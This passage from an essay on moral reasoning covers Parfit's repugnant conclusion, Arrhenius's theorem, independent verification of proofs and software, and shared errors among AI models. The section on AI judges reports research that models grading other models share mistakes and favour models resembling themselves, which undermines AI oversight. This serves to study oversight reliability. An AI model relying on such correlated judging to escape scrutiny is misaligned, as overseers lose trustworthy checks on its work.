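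Mathematicians rarely have to do anything like this, because they are usually much surer of the axioms than of any opinion they held about the theorem beforehand, and often they held none. When a result about infinite sets conflicts with their intuitions, they have learned to distrust the intuitions.

### Parfit's argument in numbers

In ethics, people often feel as sure that a conclusion is false as that its premises are true. The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's work on comparing populations of different sizes. *Was lockdown life worth living?* explains that Parfit compared a population A, whose members all have an excellent quality of life, with a population B twice as large, whose members each have about two-thirds as much wellbeing. People in B might have worse housing, overcrowded schools and lower incomes, but their lives are still good.

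Let 0 stand for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and let A be 10 billion people at 100. Now imagine A+, which has the same 10 billion people at 100 and another 10 billion, somewhere else, at 30. Finally, B is 20 billion people at 67. The argument that B is better than A needs four premises:

1. **Mere addition:** adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. So A+ is not worse than A.
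2. **Equality:** if two populations are the same size, and one has perfect equality and a higher average, it is better than an unequal one. A+ has an average of 65, so B is better than A+.
3. **Comparability:** of any two populations, one is better or they are equally good. So A+ is at least as good as A.
4. **Transitivity:** if B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.

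We can repeat the argument with B in place of A. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by a third. After 12 rounds there are about 41 trillion people at 0.8, and by transitivity this population is better than the original 10 billion at 100. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion: for any large population of people with excellent lives, there is a much larger one that would be better, although its members' lives are barely worth living.

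Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls a version like this one similar but not identical to Parfit's own paradox. Parfit told Arrhenius that he rejected mere addition when the extra people are much worse off than the rest. But the argument can avoid large gaps. Suppose that in each round the extra people are only 10% worse off, and equalizing then brings everyone to 96% of the previous level. It now takes 113 rounds to get below 1, and the final population is about 10⁴⁴, but nobody is ever much worse off than anybody else.

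### Arrhenius's theorem

One might simply drop mere addition. Arrhenius proved that this does not solve the problem, because three other conditions also lead to trouble:

- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **Addition:** if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
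- **Priority:** for some number of people, adding that many excellent lives and one life slightly worse than nothing is at least as good as adding the same total number of lives barely worth living.

Any ranking of populations by welfare that meets these conditions implies at least one of three unwelcome conclusions. The first is the repugnant conclusion. The second, the sadistic conclusion, is that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. The third, the anti-egalitarian conclusion, is that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.

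To see why, suppose a ranking avoids all three conclusions. Count 100 as an excellent life and 1 to 4 as barely worth living. Since the ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion, some population at 100 is at least as good as every population at 4 or below. Say that it has 10 billion people, and that the number in the priority condition is 1,000. Now compare five populations:

- **P:** 1.01 trillion and 1,000 people at 2.
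- **Q:** 10 billion and 1,000 people at 100, and a trillion at 1.
- **R:** 10 billion and 1,000 people at 100, and one person slightly below 0.
- **S:** 10 billion people at 100, and 1,001 at 4.
- **T:** 10 billion people at 100, and a trillion and 1,000 at 3.

The proof goes round in a circle:

1. P is at least as good as Q, because P is equal, the same size, and has a slightly higher average.
2. Q is at least as good as R, because otherwise it would be better to add one miserable person than a trillion people with lives worth living.
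3. R is at least as good as S, by the priority condition.
4. The 10 billion people at 100 are, on their own, at least as good as 1.01 trillion and 1,000 people at 4, who are at least as good as T, whose average is just under 4. So if adding the 1,001 people in S does not make the 10 billion worse, S is at least as good as T. If it does, the addition condition implies that adding the larger and worse-off group in T is at least as bad. Either way, S is at least as good as T.
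5. T is better than P, by dominance, because everyone in T is at 3 or more.

Steps 1 to 4 imply that P is at least as good as T, and step 5 implies that it is worse. No ranking can satisfy both claims. The proof is correct, so anyone who dislikes the result has to give up a condition, accept one of the conclusions, or deny that all populations can be ranked against each other. Arrhenius grants that the theorem fails if some populations are incomparable, but doubts that anyone who cares only about welfare has a good reason to think they are.

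### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting a premise

Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer accept the repugnant conclusion. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, list several reasons why the intuition against it may be unreliable, many of which come from Huemer. People cannot really grasp very large numbers, and they are bad at adding up many small benefits. They may imagine themselves in the populations they compare, and so prefer the one where they would be better off. They may also mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one.

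Parfit (2016) replied to the point about numbers by arguing that although we may be unable to imagine a trillion people, we can understand the claim that no number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good ones. That is fair, but understanding a claim doesn't show that one's feelings about it are reliable.

Accepting the repugnant conclusion may not resolve the difficulty either. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* presents a theorem that replaces the requirement to avoid that conclusion with a weaker and more compelling condition. Someone who accepts the conclusion must therefore still reject at least one of the theorem's conditions.

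The most popular premise to reject is mere addition. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If the level is 20, a life at 19 makes the world slightly worse, and a vast population near 0 has a large negative total. But adding a hundred people at 19 counts as −100, while adding one person at −10 counts as −30. The proposal therefore implies that it would be better to add the one person, whose life is worse than nothing, than the hundred. This is called the sadistic conclusion.

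Ranking populations by their average welfare also violates mere addition, and Zuber and colleagues point out that it leads to its own repugnant conclusion. Suppose a thousand people in the past had dreadful lives, with welfare of −100. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −98, but adding a thousand at 1 raises it to about −50. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the thousand people with lives barely worth living.

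A much shorter argument also reaches the repugnant conclusion without mere addition. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* derives it from two conditions. The first is that, of two equally large populations with perfect equality, the one whose members are better off is better. The second is that enough extra people can always make up for a small drop in everyone's welfare. Applying the second condition repeatedly, starting from excellent lives, eventually leads to a population whose lives are barely worth living. To stop this sequence, someone has to say that at some point a slight loss in welfare outweighs any gain in numbers.

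In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists signed Zuber and colleagues' statement that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They did not endorse the conclusion, and they had different reasons for not treating it as a decisive test. Some think the intuition against it is unreliable, some think the idea of a life barely worth living is unclear, and some care more about populations that could exist. The statement adds that Parfit, late in his life, called it a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible. The signatures suggest that rejecting a theory because it implies the repugnant conclusion no longer seems obviously right to most people in the field, as it once did, though they don't prove that Parfit was right.

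### How sure of the premises, how sure of the conclusion

Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of Parfit's four premises, and her doubts about them are independent. She should then be about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The conclusion is true whenever they are, so she should be at least that sure of it. If she is only 5% sure of it, her beliefs are incoherent, and she has to revise something.

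Even if her doubts are connected, four doubts of 10% add up to at most 40%, so she must be at least 60% sure that all four premises are true. If her doubts are independent, she could keep the conclusion at 5% by lowering her confidence in every premise to about 47%, or by leaving three at 90% and lowering the fourth to about 7%.

Coherence alone does not determine which revision she should make. In one simple method, she starts with how sure she was of the premises and the conclusion before she noticed the connection. The argument shows that the premises cannot all be true if the conclusion is false, so she removes that possibility and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion. The table assumes four premises and treats all her starting opinions as independent.

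| Each premise before | Conclusion before | Each premise after | Conclusion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 73% | 13% |
| 90% | 50% | 85% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 98% | 93% |

Someone in the first row mostly responds with modus tollens. She still finds each premise likely, but her confidence that all four are true has fallen from 66% to 9%. Someone in the last row started out just as sceptical of the conclusion, but now believes it because she was almost certain of the premises. Most mathematicians seem to be in a similar position when they learn about the Banach–Tarski theorem.

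Real people don't reason like this, and Harman argues that they could not, except in very special cases, because the number of combinations to keep track of grows too fast. But the table shows why equally valid arguments can reasonably have opposite effects. A proof assistant could certify the arguments in all three rows as valid.

A long argument with many separate premises is easier to resist. Someone who is 90% sure of each of 40 independent premises need only be about 1.5% sure that all of them are true, so she can keep the conclusion at 5% without contradicting herself. The repugnant conclusion is harder to resist because every round of the argument uses the same four premises, so adding rounds doesn't make it less likely that all the premises are true.

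### When an AI supplies the derivation

Suppose an AI gives the woman the 113-round version of Parfit's argument as a formal proof. The list of premises mentions mere addition once. She thinks of adding happy people to a happy world and agrees. But perhaps she also thinks, without ever having put it into words, that there is no point in creating lives below 20. Then she would accept the first 37 rounds and object only in the 38th, when the extra people first fall below that level. She would have noticed the conflict sooner in a short argument, but in a long one, a premise that seems harmless in the list can be applied many rounds later to a case she rejects.

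She can still find where she disagrees without reading the proof, in the way that mathematicians could test induction. She could restrict mere addition to people above 20 and run the checker again. The kernel would reject the 38th round, which would show her the step she disputes. The AI might then find another proof that avoids the restricted premise, and she would have to look at what it used instead. She could also ask the AI for the least plausible case to which the proof applies each premise. If she doesn't want to rely on its answer, she can have the proof rechecked with that case excluded.

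If she can't find the false premise, she may still be right to reject the conclusion. Harman points out that a rational person who knows she makes mistakes ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, without knowing which. But she should be less comfortable rejecting the conclusion than someone who has good reasons to give up a particular premise. Otherwise she could dismiss any argument she dislikes.

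The AI has also made a choice that the kernel did not check. Parfit's four premises and the denial of the repugnant conclusion cannot all be true. The AI could present this inconsistency as a proof of the repugnant conclusion, or it could start from the claim that 41 trillion lives barely worth living are not better than 10 billion excellent ones and use the same logic to prove that mere addition is false. Lean would accept either proof. Choosing which claim to give up is a moral judgment, so someone who accepts the AI's conclusion because the proof passed is trusting the AI's moral judgment as well as the checker.

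### Particular judgments and where they come from

G. E. Moore thought that some particular beliefs can withstand any philosophical argument. He was surer that he was holding a pencil than he was of any premise a sceptic might use to show that he could not know it. In 2005 Thomas Kelly examined whether any beliefs really are that secure. Some moral beliefs seem to be. If an AI produced a valid argument that torturing a child for fun is fine, the sensible response would be to conclude that a premise was false, even if nobody ever found out which.

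A strong conviction that a conclusion is false does not always justify rejecting the argument for it. In 1792 Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's book on the rights of women with an anonymous *Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. He suggested that if her arguments were good, they would apply to animals too, which he took to be absurd. He was reasoning by modus tollens, and he was wrong about women and may have been wrong about animals. A slave owner who was certain of his right to own people could have rejected every argument for abolition in the same way.

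Peter Singer thinks people should ask where their intuitions come from. He relied partly on work by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who reported in 2001 that dilemmas like pushing a man in front of a trolley produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than dilemmas like diverting the trolley with a switch. Singer thinks this is because our ancestors could harm each other only at close range, so people evolved a strong reaction to that kind of violence and none to switches. He argues that if this is the only reason pushing seems worse, the feeling is no evidence that it is worse.

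Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the brain scans contribute little to the argument. The argument depends on the premise that killing at close quarters is morally no different from killing at a distance, which people can judge only by moral intuition. Evolution and upbringing presumably shaped people's sympathy for equality and their belief that pain is bad, as well as their horror of pushing someone to his death. If such a history discredited an intuition, it would also discredit the premises of most moral arguments. Even professional philosophers' judgments of both cases and principles are swayed by the order and wording in which they are presented.

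Debunking an intuition is more convincing when it explains why that intuition would go wrong in a particular case without also undermining the argument's premises. Huemer's suggestion that people cannot grasp large numbers does this fairly well. It gives a reason to doubt a feeling about 41 trillion people, but hardly bears on the claim that an equal population with higher average wellbeing is better. It works less well for mere addition, which people may also endorse without imagining huge numbers of extra people.

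The same question applies to the woman and her fish. If she rejects an AI's argument because eating fish is obviously fine, she should notice that she enjoys it, grew up with it and would find it a nuisance to stop. She might well believe that eating fish is fine even if it were wrong. Her certainty that torturing a child is wrong has no similar explanation. So an argument against eating fish should be more likely to change her mind than an argument that excuses torture, even if she feels equally sure that both conclusions are false.

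## Independence: second checks and errors that checkers share

Suppose the woman who is unsure about eating fish asks five AIs whether it is wrong, and they all say it is. Their agreement seems to be stronger evidence than one AI's answer, but how much stronger depends on whether all five would have made the same mistake.

Two checks are independent if learning that one has gone wrong does not change the chance that the other has. Suppose a referee misses a fatal error in a proof one time in ten. If a colleague is equally good and independent of him, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if the colleague learned the subject from him and misses exactly the same errors, both will miss it one time in ten, and the colleague's report adds nothing. Most pairs of checks fall in between.

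### Proving the four-colour theorem again

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. They soon gave up and worked out their own proof. The journal's referees had gone through the part meant to be checked by hand, but Thomas (1998) wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that he knew of no complete independent verification of it. The most thorough attempt he knew of was by a master's student, who checked about 40% of one part in the year he had.

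The new proof has the same basic idea as Appel and Haken's, but it uses only 633 configurations instead of nearly 1,500, and 32 discharging rules instead of 487. Appel and Haken had shown by hand that their set of configurations was unavoidable, while the new team did this by computer and wrote out the argument in about 13,000 lines, each of which a person could in theory check.

A slip in Appel and Haken's hand calculations therefore could not have affected the new proof. A mistake in the theory of reducibility would have spoiled both proofs, because the two teams tested configurations in almost the same way. Such a mistake was less likely to go unnoticed, because people can follow that theory and mathematicians had been studying it for decades. The two proofs differ most in the long calculations, where an unnoticed mistake was most likely.

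Two of Thomas's students then each verified one part of the new programs, and one of them wrote his own version in a different programming language. A student elsewhere, Gašper Fijavž, confirmed both parts with programs of his own. Nobody had proved that the compilers or the hardware were free of faults, but Thomas thought a computer fault was far less likely to produce the same wrong answer on every machine than a person was to make a mistake in checking as many cases.

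Gonthier (2008) pointed out in *Formal Proof* that running the same code several times is "blind to the most common cause of 'computer' error: programmer error". In 2000 he set out to prove in Coq that part of the 1990s code was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether his formal description of what the code should do was right. He could settle that only by formalizing the whole theorem, which he finished in 2005.

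In one respect this was the least independent of the three proofs. Gonthier used the same 633 configurations as the 1990s team and followed their search for unavoidable ones. But the list was checked in Coq. If one of the 633 had not been reducible, its test would have failed, and if the list had been too short, the proof that every relevant map contains one of them would have failed. Borrowing from an earlier proof does no harm if the new check would expose a mistake in what it borrows. Similarly, a doctor who has read a colleague's diagnosis can still give a second opinion if she orders her own blood test instead of simply agreeing.

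Other parts of the proof were new. Gonthier could not rely on pictures, so he represented maps as finite sets of points with three functions that lead from one point to another. He proved that his program for testing reducibility was correct, and he avoided a "folklore" theorem that the 1990s code had depended on. He stated the final theorem using about 40 lines of elementary topology and about 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. A sceptic can therefore check what the theorem means without reading the 5,000 lines of combinatorics behind an earlier version.

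Someone who relies only on this proof still depends on a single proof assistant. For the Riemann hypothesis, people ran several kernels written in different programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. That seems right, but DeMillo and Lipton report that Lean's kernel and the separate checker nanoda both accepted the same invalid proofs.

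### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and uses the answer most of them give. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a thousand. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Some early experiments with this method assumed that failures were independent and counted an answer as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not have detected a mistake that both versions made. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

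Knight and Leveson gave 27 students the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and they were instructed not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

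Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

In one pair, a program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs and a program from Irvine failed on 936, including all of those 323. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

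Programs can share faults even when nobody copies. The students named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest. One was deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. If the points are in line, the angle is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two and 0 when it lies to one side of them. More than one student remembered only one of these cases. Experience did not prevent shared faults either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

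Knight and Leveson tested one fairly small problem, mostly with people who had little professional experience. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would probably not reduce shared failures much.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

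The most common mistake, an easy one for people to make too, was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removes a mistake that only one member of a group makes, but not one that most of the members share. Ron and colleagues found that a few recurring mistakes caused most of the failures.

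### AI judges that make the same mistakes

People increasingly use one AI to mark the work of another, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. On another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

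Chance is a weak baseline here, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably also agree on them more often than chance predicts. But a tempting answer that fools one judge is still likely to fool the next, as happened with the points in a line.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models built on the same underlying design. Two models from different companies chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design, so the models people would most like to use as judges tend to be less independent of one another.

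In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are after correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree 82% of the time even if they are independent. After this correction, AI judges still gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

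Kim and colleagues show that when an AI judge would itself give a wrong answer, it marks the same answer from another model as correct. The judges in their study therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

Using a different kind of AI as a second checker may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two decision models, another type of AI judge, and found that the two types tended to make errors on the same cases. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include training, a tendency to read instructions too literally and a reluctance to award top marks, but the data did not show which were responsible. An "error" here is a disagreement with human raters, who sometimes disagreed with each other,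 so a few of the shared errors may have been the raters' own.

There are at least three reasons to expect models to share errors on moral questions too:

- **Shared text.** Developers train their models on much of the same writing, so a mistake that is common on the internet is likely to reach most of them.
- **Shared raters.** If the people who rate models' answers for different developers have similar backgrounds and follow similar guidelines, they will reward similar opinions.
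- **Models that learn from models.** A developer may train a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model can then inherit the old one's mistakes, even if a different company made it.

### Five judges who agree

A calculation shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose the woman thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then asks five judges who are each right 80% of the time. All five say it is true.

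If the five are independent, they would all say this about 33% of the time when the claim is true (0.8⁵) and about 0.03% of the time when it is false (0.2⁵). She should therefore be 99.9% sure that the claim is true.

Now suppose that half the time all five repeat a single judgment, and the other half of the time they judge independently. She cannot tell which has happened.

1. If the claim is true, they all say so 80% of the time when they are repeating one judgment, and 33% of the time when they are not. The average is about 56%.
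2. If the claim is false, they all say that it is true 20% of the time when they are repeating one judgment, and almost never when they are not. The average is about 10%.
3. So she should be about 85% sure that the claim is true (0.56 divided by 0.56 + 0.10).

The chance that the claim is false has gone from one in a thousand to about one in seven. More judges would not help:

| Judges, all in agreement | If they are independent | If half the time they repeat one judgment |
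|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 82% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 80% |

The right-hand column falls because unanimity becomes a sign that the judges are not independent. Twenty independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would all recognize a true claim only about 1% of the time. If twenty judges do agree, they are almost certainly repeating one judgment, so the woman has in effect consulted one judge.

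In this example, a four-to-one vote would be better evidence than a unanimous one. The disagreement shows that the judges were not repeating a single judgment, so she should be about 98% sure that the majority is right. The example is simplified, since real judges may share some errors and not others, but it suggests that she should be more impressed by a group of AIs that sometimes disagree than by a group that never does.

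Even a little repetition should noticeably lower her confidence. If the five judges repeat one judgment only 10% of the time, she should be about 95% sure. To get back above 99%, she would need to know that they do it no more than about 1% of the time, which would be hard to find out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for programs that have to be extremely reliable. Roughly, shared failures would be so rare that nobody could run enough tests to count them.

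### Moral biases that models share

Researchers have found that several models share biases on moral questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study put 22 dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 and to a representative sample of 285 Americans, according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

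Many people have an omission bias, meaning they prefer doing nothing to acting, even when acting would turn out at least as well. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people did. Cheung and colleagues found this again in a second study, with 490 people. All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a second bias that could make their advice depend on how someone phrased the question. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas.

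Suppose a man asks five models with this tendency whether he should report a colleague for falsifying expenses, and all five say no. They might also all have said no if he had asked whether he should keep quiet. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that he should keep quiet, because it comes more from their shared bias toward answering "no" than from the merits of reporting.

These were models from 2024, and newer ones may not have the same biases. Such results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views could not be upheld. If a layout nudges every model towards the same option, a researcher may mistake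 their shared reaction to the layout for a shared moral view.

Some shared biases probably come from people. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. The models may have learned this bias from the human writing they were trained on. If so, someone who noticed that most people and most AIs blamed the car might mistake the AIs' agreement for independent confirmation of the human verdict.

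### What independence could mean in ethics

All the measurements of shared error relied on knowing the right answers. Knight and Leveson had a thoroughly tested program to compare the others with, and Kim and colleagues had the answers to the multiple-choice questions. Nobody has an answer key for disputed moral questions. Researchers can measure how often moral judges agree, but they cannot easily tell whether the judges agree because they are right or because they share a bias.

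Testing for consistency partly avoids this problem. Cheung and colleagues could show that a model was unreliable without knowing what anybody ought to do, because answering "no" both to acting and to not acting is a contradiction. Asking each of the five AIs the question in several forms would expose such contradictions, but not a bias that affects every wording equally.

She could also look for judges who are likely to make different mistakes. They might differ in several ways:

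- **Data.** A model trained mainly on the writings of one religious or philosophical tradition would probably have different blind spots from a model trained on another. This would be much less true of two models trained on most of the internet.
- **Methods.** An AI might derive a conclusion from premises she accepts, while another predicts what she would think after a month of reading. These methods can fail for different reasons. Debate between two AIs would be another method, but if both are copies of the same model, neither may notice a mistake that they share.
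- **Cultures.** People who grew up with different customs are less likely to have absorbed the same prejudice. If Hindu, Muslim and secular advisers all reach the same verdict, it is hard to attribute their agreement to one religion.
- **Humans and machines.** A person can draw on experiences that no AI has had, such as being in pain. But she may also have read the same books as the AI, or spent the afternoon talking to it.

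None of these differences guarantees independence. Many societies that had little or no contact with each other accepted slavery. In each of them, powerful people benefited from owning slaves, and the people who wrote about morality were rarely slaves. Many separate judges can therefore reach the same wrong conclusion because they share an interest in it, just as the students in Virginia and Irvine forgot the same case because it was easy to forget.

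If nearly every culture approves of eating fish, this may similarly be because fish are nutritious and cannot object. The woman would learn more from people whose interests conflict. An animal rights campaigner and the owner of a fish farm are both likely to be biased, but if they agreed that a particular way of killing fish was cruel, neither one's bias would easily explain the agreement.

The campaigner and the farmer are still both human, and people may find it hard to sympathize with an animal that does not scream or change its expression. An AI that learned from human writing might have the same difficulty. The woman could test this by describing an imaginary animal that has a fish's nervous system but whimpers when hurt, and asking whether it would be wrong to farm it. If the AI objects to farming the whimpering animal but not to farming fish, its verdict probably depends on the whimper.

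## Degrees of acceptance: how much to believe and when to act

After allowing for the errors her AI advisers share, the woman may conclude that eating fish is probably fine but could well be wrong. She still has to decide whether to eat it, and whether to do anything about other people eating it.

### Belief, working assumption and imposition

Accepting a claim can mean believing it, using it as a working assumption, or imposing it on other people. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished the first two, and Gilbert and Pilchman quote his definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. To believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one considers it. To accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whether or not one feels that it is true. "Working assumption" is a clearer name for what Cohen calls acceptance.

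Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the example of a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty but treats him as innocent in court. She can choose to do this, but she can't choose to believe he is innocent, because her beliefs respond to the evidence. She can also drop the assumption at brunch with friends. According to Cohen, belief comes in degrees, but a working assumption is all or nothing. The lawyer may be 30% sure that her client is innocent, but in court she either treats him as innocent or doesn't.

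Number theorists worked like this for decades, proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", whether or not they believed it. Proof checkers can handle such assumptions too. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps out Alpöge's proof and shows that a kernel separately checked one large part of it, which derives the hypothesis from an estimate about sums over primes. That part explicitly assumes the estimate, and the rest of the proof establishes it. The result does not cover every wider version of the hypothesis, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), so mathematicians who need those versions must still assume them.

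The woman could treat the AI's verdict in the same way. She could suppose that a fish's pain matters as much as the AI claims, and work out what else would follow about mussels, mousetraps or her cat's dinner. She risks little as long as she remembers that this is only an assumption. Mathematicians rarely forget their assumptions, because these are part of the theorem, but people who repeat a moral claim often leave out the doubts they started with.

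Imposing a claim means making other people live by it, for example by banning fish farms. If the claim is false, most of the harm falls on people who may never have believed it.

### How far an AI's word should move a belief

Suppose that only 2% of surprising moral claims of a certain kind are true. An AI affirms 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Out of 10,000 such claims:

- 200 are true, and the AI affirms 180 of them.
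- 9,800 are false, and the AI affirms 490 of them.

The AI therefore affirms 670 claims, of which 180 are true. If the woman knows nothing about a claim except that the AI affirms it, she should be about 27% sure that it is true. The AI gives the right answer about 95% of the time, but most of the claims it affirms are false because it judges far more false claims than true ones.

Now suppose a checker also passes 90% of the true claims, but only one false claim in a million. It would pass the same 180 true claims, with only about a 1% chance of passing any of the 9,800 false ones. She should then be more than 99.99% sure of any claim it passes.

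| False claims that get through | If the claim starts at 2% | If the claim starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 27% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 65% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The woman has not followed any reasoning in either case, so her lack of understanding can't explain why she should be 27% sure in one and almost certain in the other. Suppose the AI also gives her an explanation that she finds clear. In the earlier example of a very fluent AI, good arguments seemed clear nine times in ten and bad ones seven times in ten. On those figures, the clear explanation would raise her confidence only from 27% to about 32%. If bad arguments seemed clear only two times in ten, it would rise to about 62%. Understanding helps when it exposes false claims, but a checker that lets through only one false claim in a million would help far more.

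The one-in-a-million figure has to include every way a false claim could get through. In mathematics, these are mostly bugs and badly translated statements. In ethics, they also include false premises, which a kernel cannot detect. If false premises let one false claim in a hundred through, the woman should be only 65% sure of a claim that passed.

All these figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones because disputed moral claims have no answer key. The 2% is also a judgment. People who think moral opinion is mostly right will start lower, and people impressed by how often it has been wrong will start higher.

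### Acting on a claim that is probably false

At 27%, the woman should not believe that eating fish is wrong, but that doesn't mean she should keep eating it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Julia, who is deciding whether to speed round a blind corner. There is probably nobody in the road, but she should slow down anyway, because hitting someone would be much worse than being a little late for work.

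MacAskill and colleagues think people should treat moral uncertainty in the same way. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. To compare two options, a person takes each moral view she thinks might be true, multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on that view by the probability that the view is true, and adds up the results for each option. She then picks the option with the higher total.

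An alternative is to do whatever is most likely to be permissible. Ted Lockhart, who wrote an earlier book on moral uncertainty, rejected this rule. MacAskill and colleagues object that it ignores how much is at stake, so it would let the woman disregard a 49% chance that she was doing something terrible.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that a person can assign a probability to a moral claim, such as 27% to the claim that eating fish is wrong, even though the claim is presumably true or false by necessity. They compare it to the thousandth digit of π. The digit is either a 7 or it isn't, and no chance is involved, but someone who has not worked it out should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7.

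Brian Weatherson rejects the whole approach. He thinks that what people ought to do depends on which moral claims are true, and that their uncertainty about morality does not change it. There may be a sense of "ought" in which he is right, just as there is a sense in which the gambler ought to bet on the correct digit. But the woman can't use that advice until she knows which moral claims are true.

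If beans would make almost as good a dinner, she loses little by being cautious. She should order them if eating fish, supposing it is wrong, would be at least four times as bad as missing out on the fish. Before the AI gave its conclusion, when she thought the claim was 2% likely to be true, eating fish would have had to be at least fifty times as bad. This resembles Enoch's argument from risk, but she doesn't have to think that the AI is a better judge than she is.

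MacAskill and colleagues warn that even this case is less simple than it looks:

- **Other moral views.** Buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals. If those animals have good lives, some views count this in favour of buying it. A restricted diet may also use up money that could help people. An extra $1.53 a week for forty years adds up to about what it cost to save a life in a poor country, on a 2016 estimate.
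- **Comparing the stakes.** Suppose the woman has always thought that a person matters 10,000 times as much as a fish, and the AI says that they matter equally. This could mean that fish matter as much as she thought people did, or that people matter as little as she thought fish did. Eating fish is a grave risk in the first case and a small one in the second.

The first point matters less for fish with bad lives, since hardly anyone thinks it is good to create miserable animals. The second is harder to deal with because she has to decide how likely each interpretation is, and a proof checker cannot help her do that.

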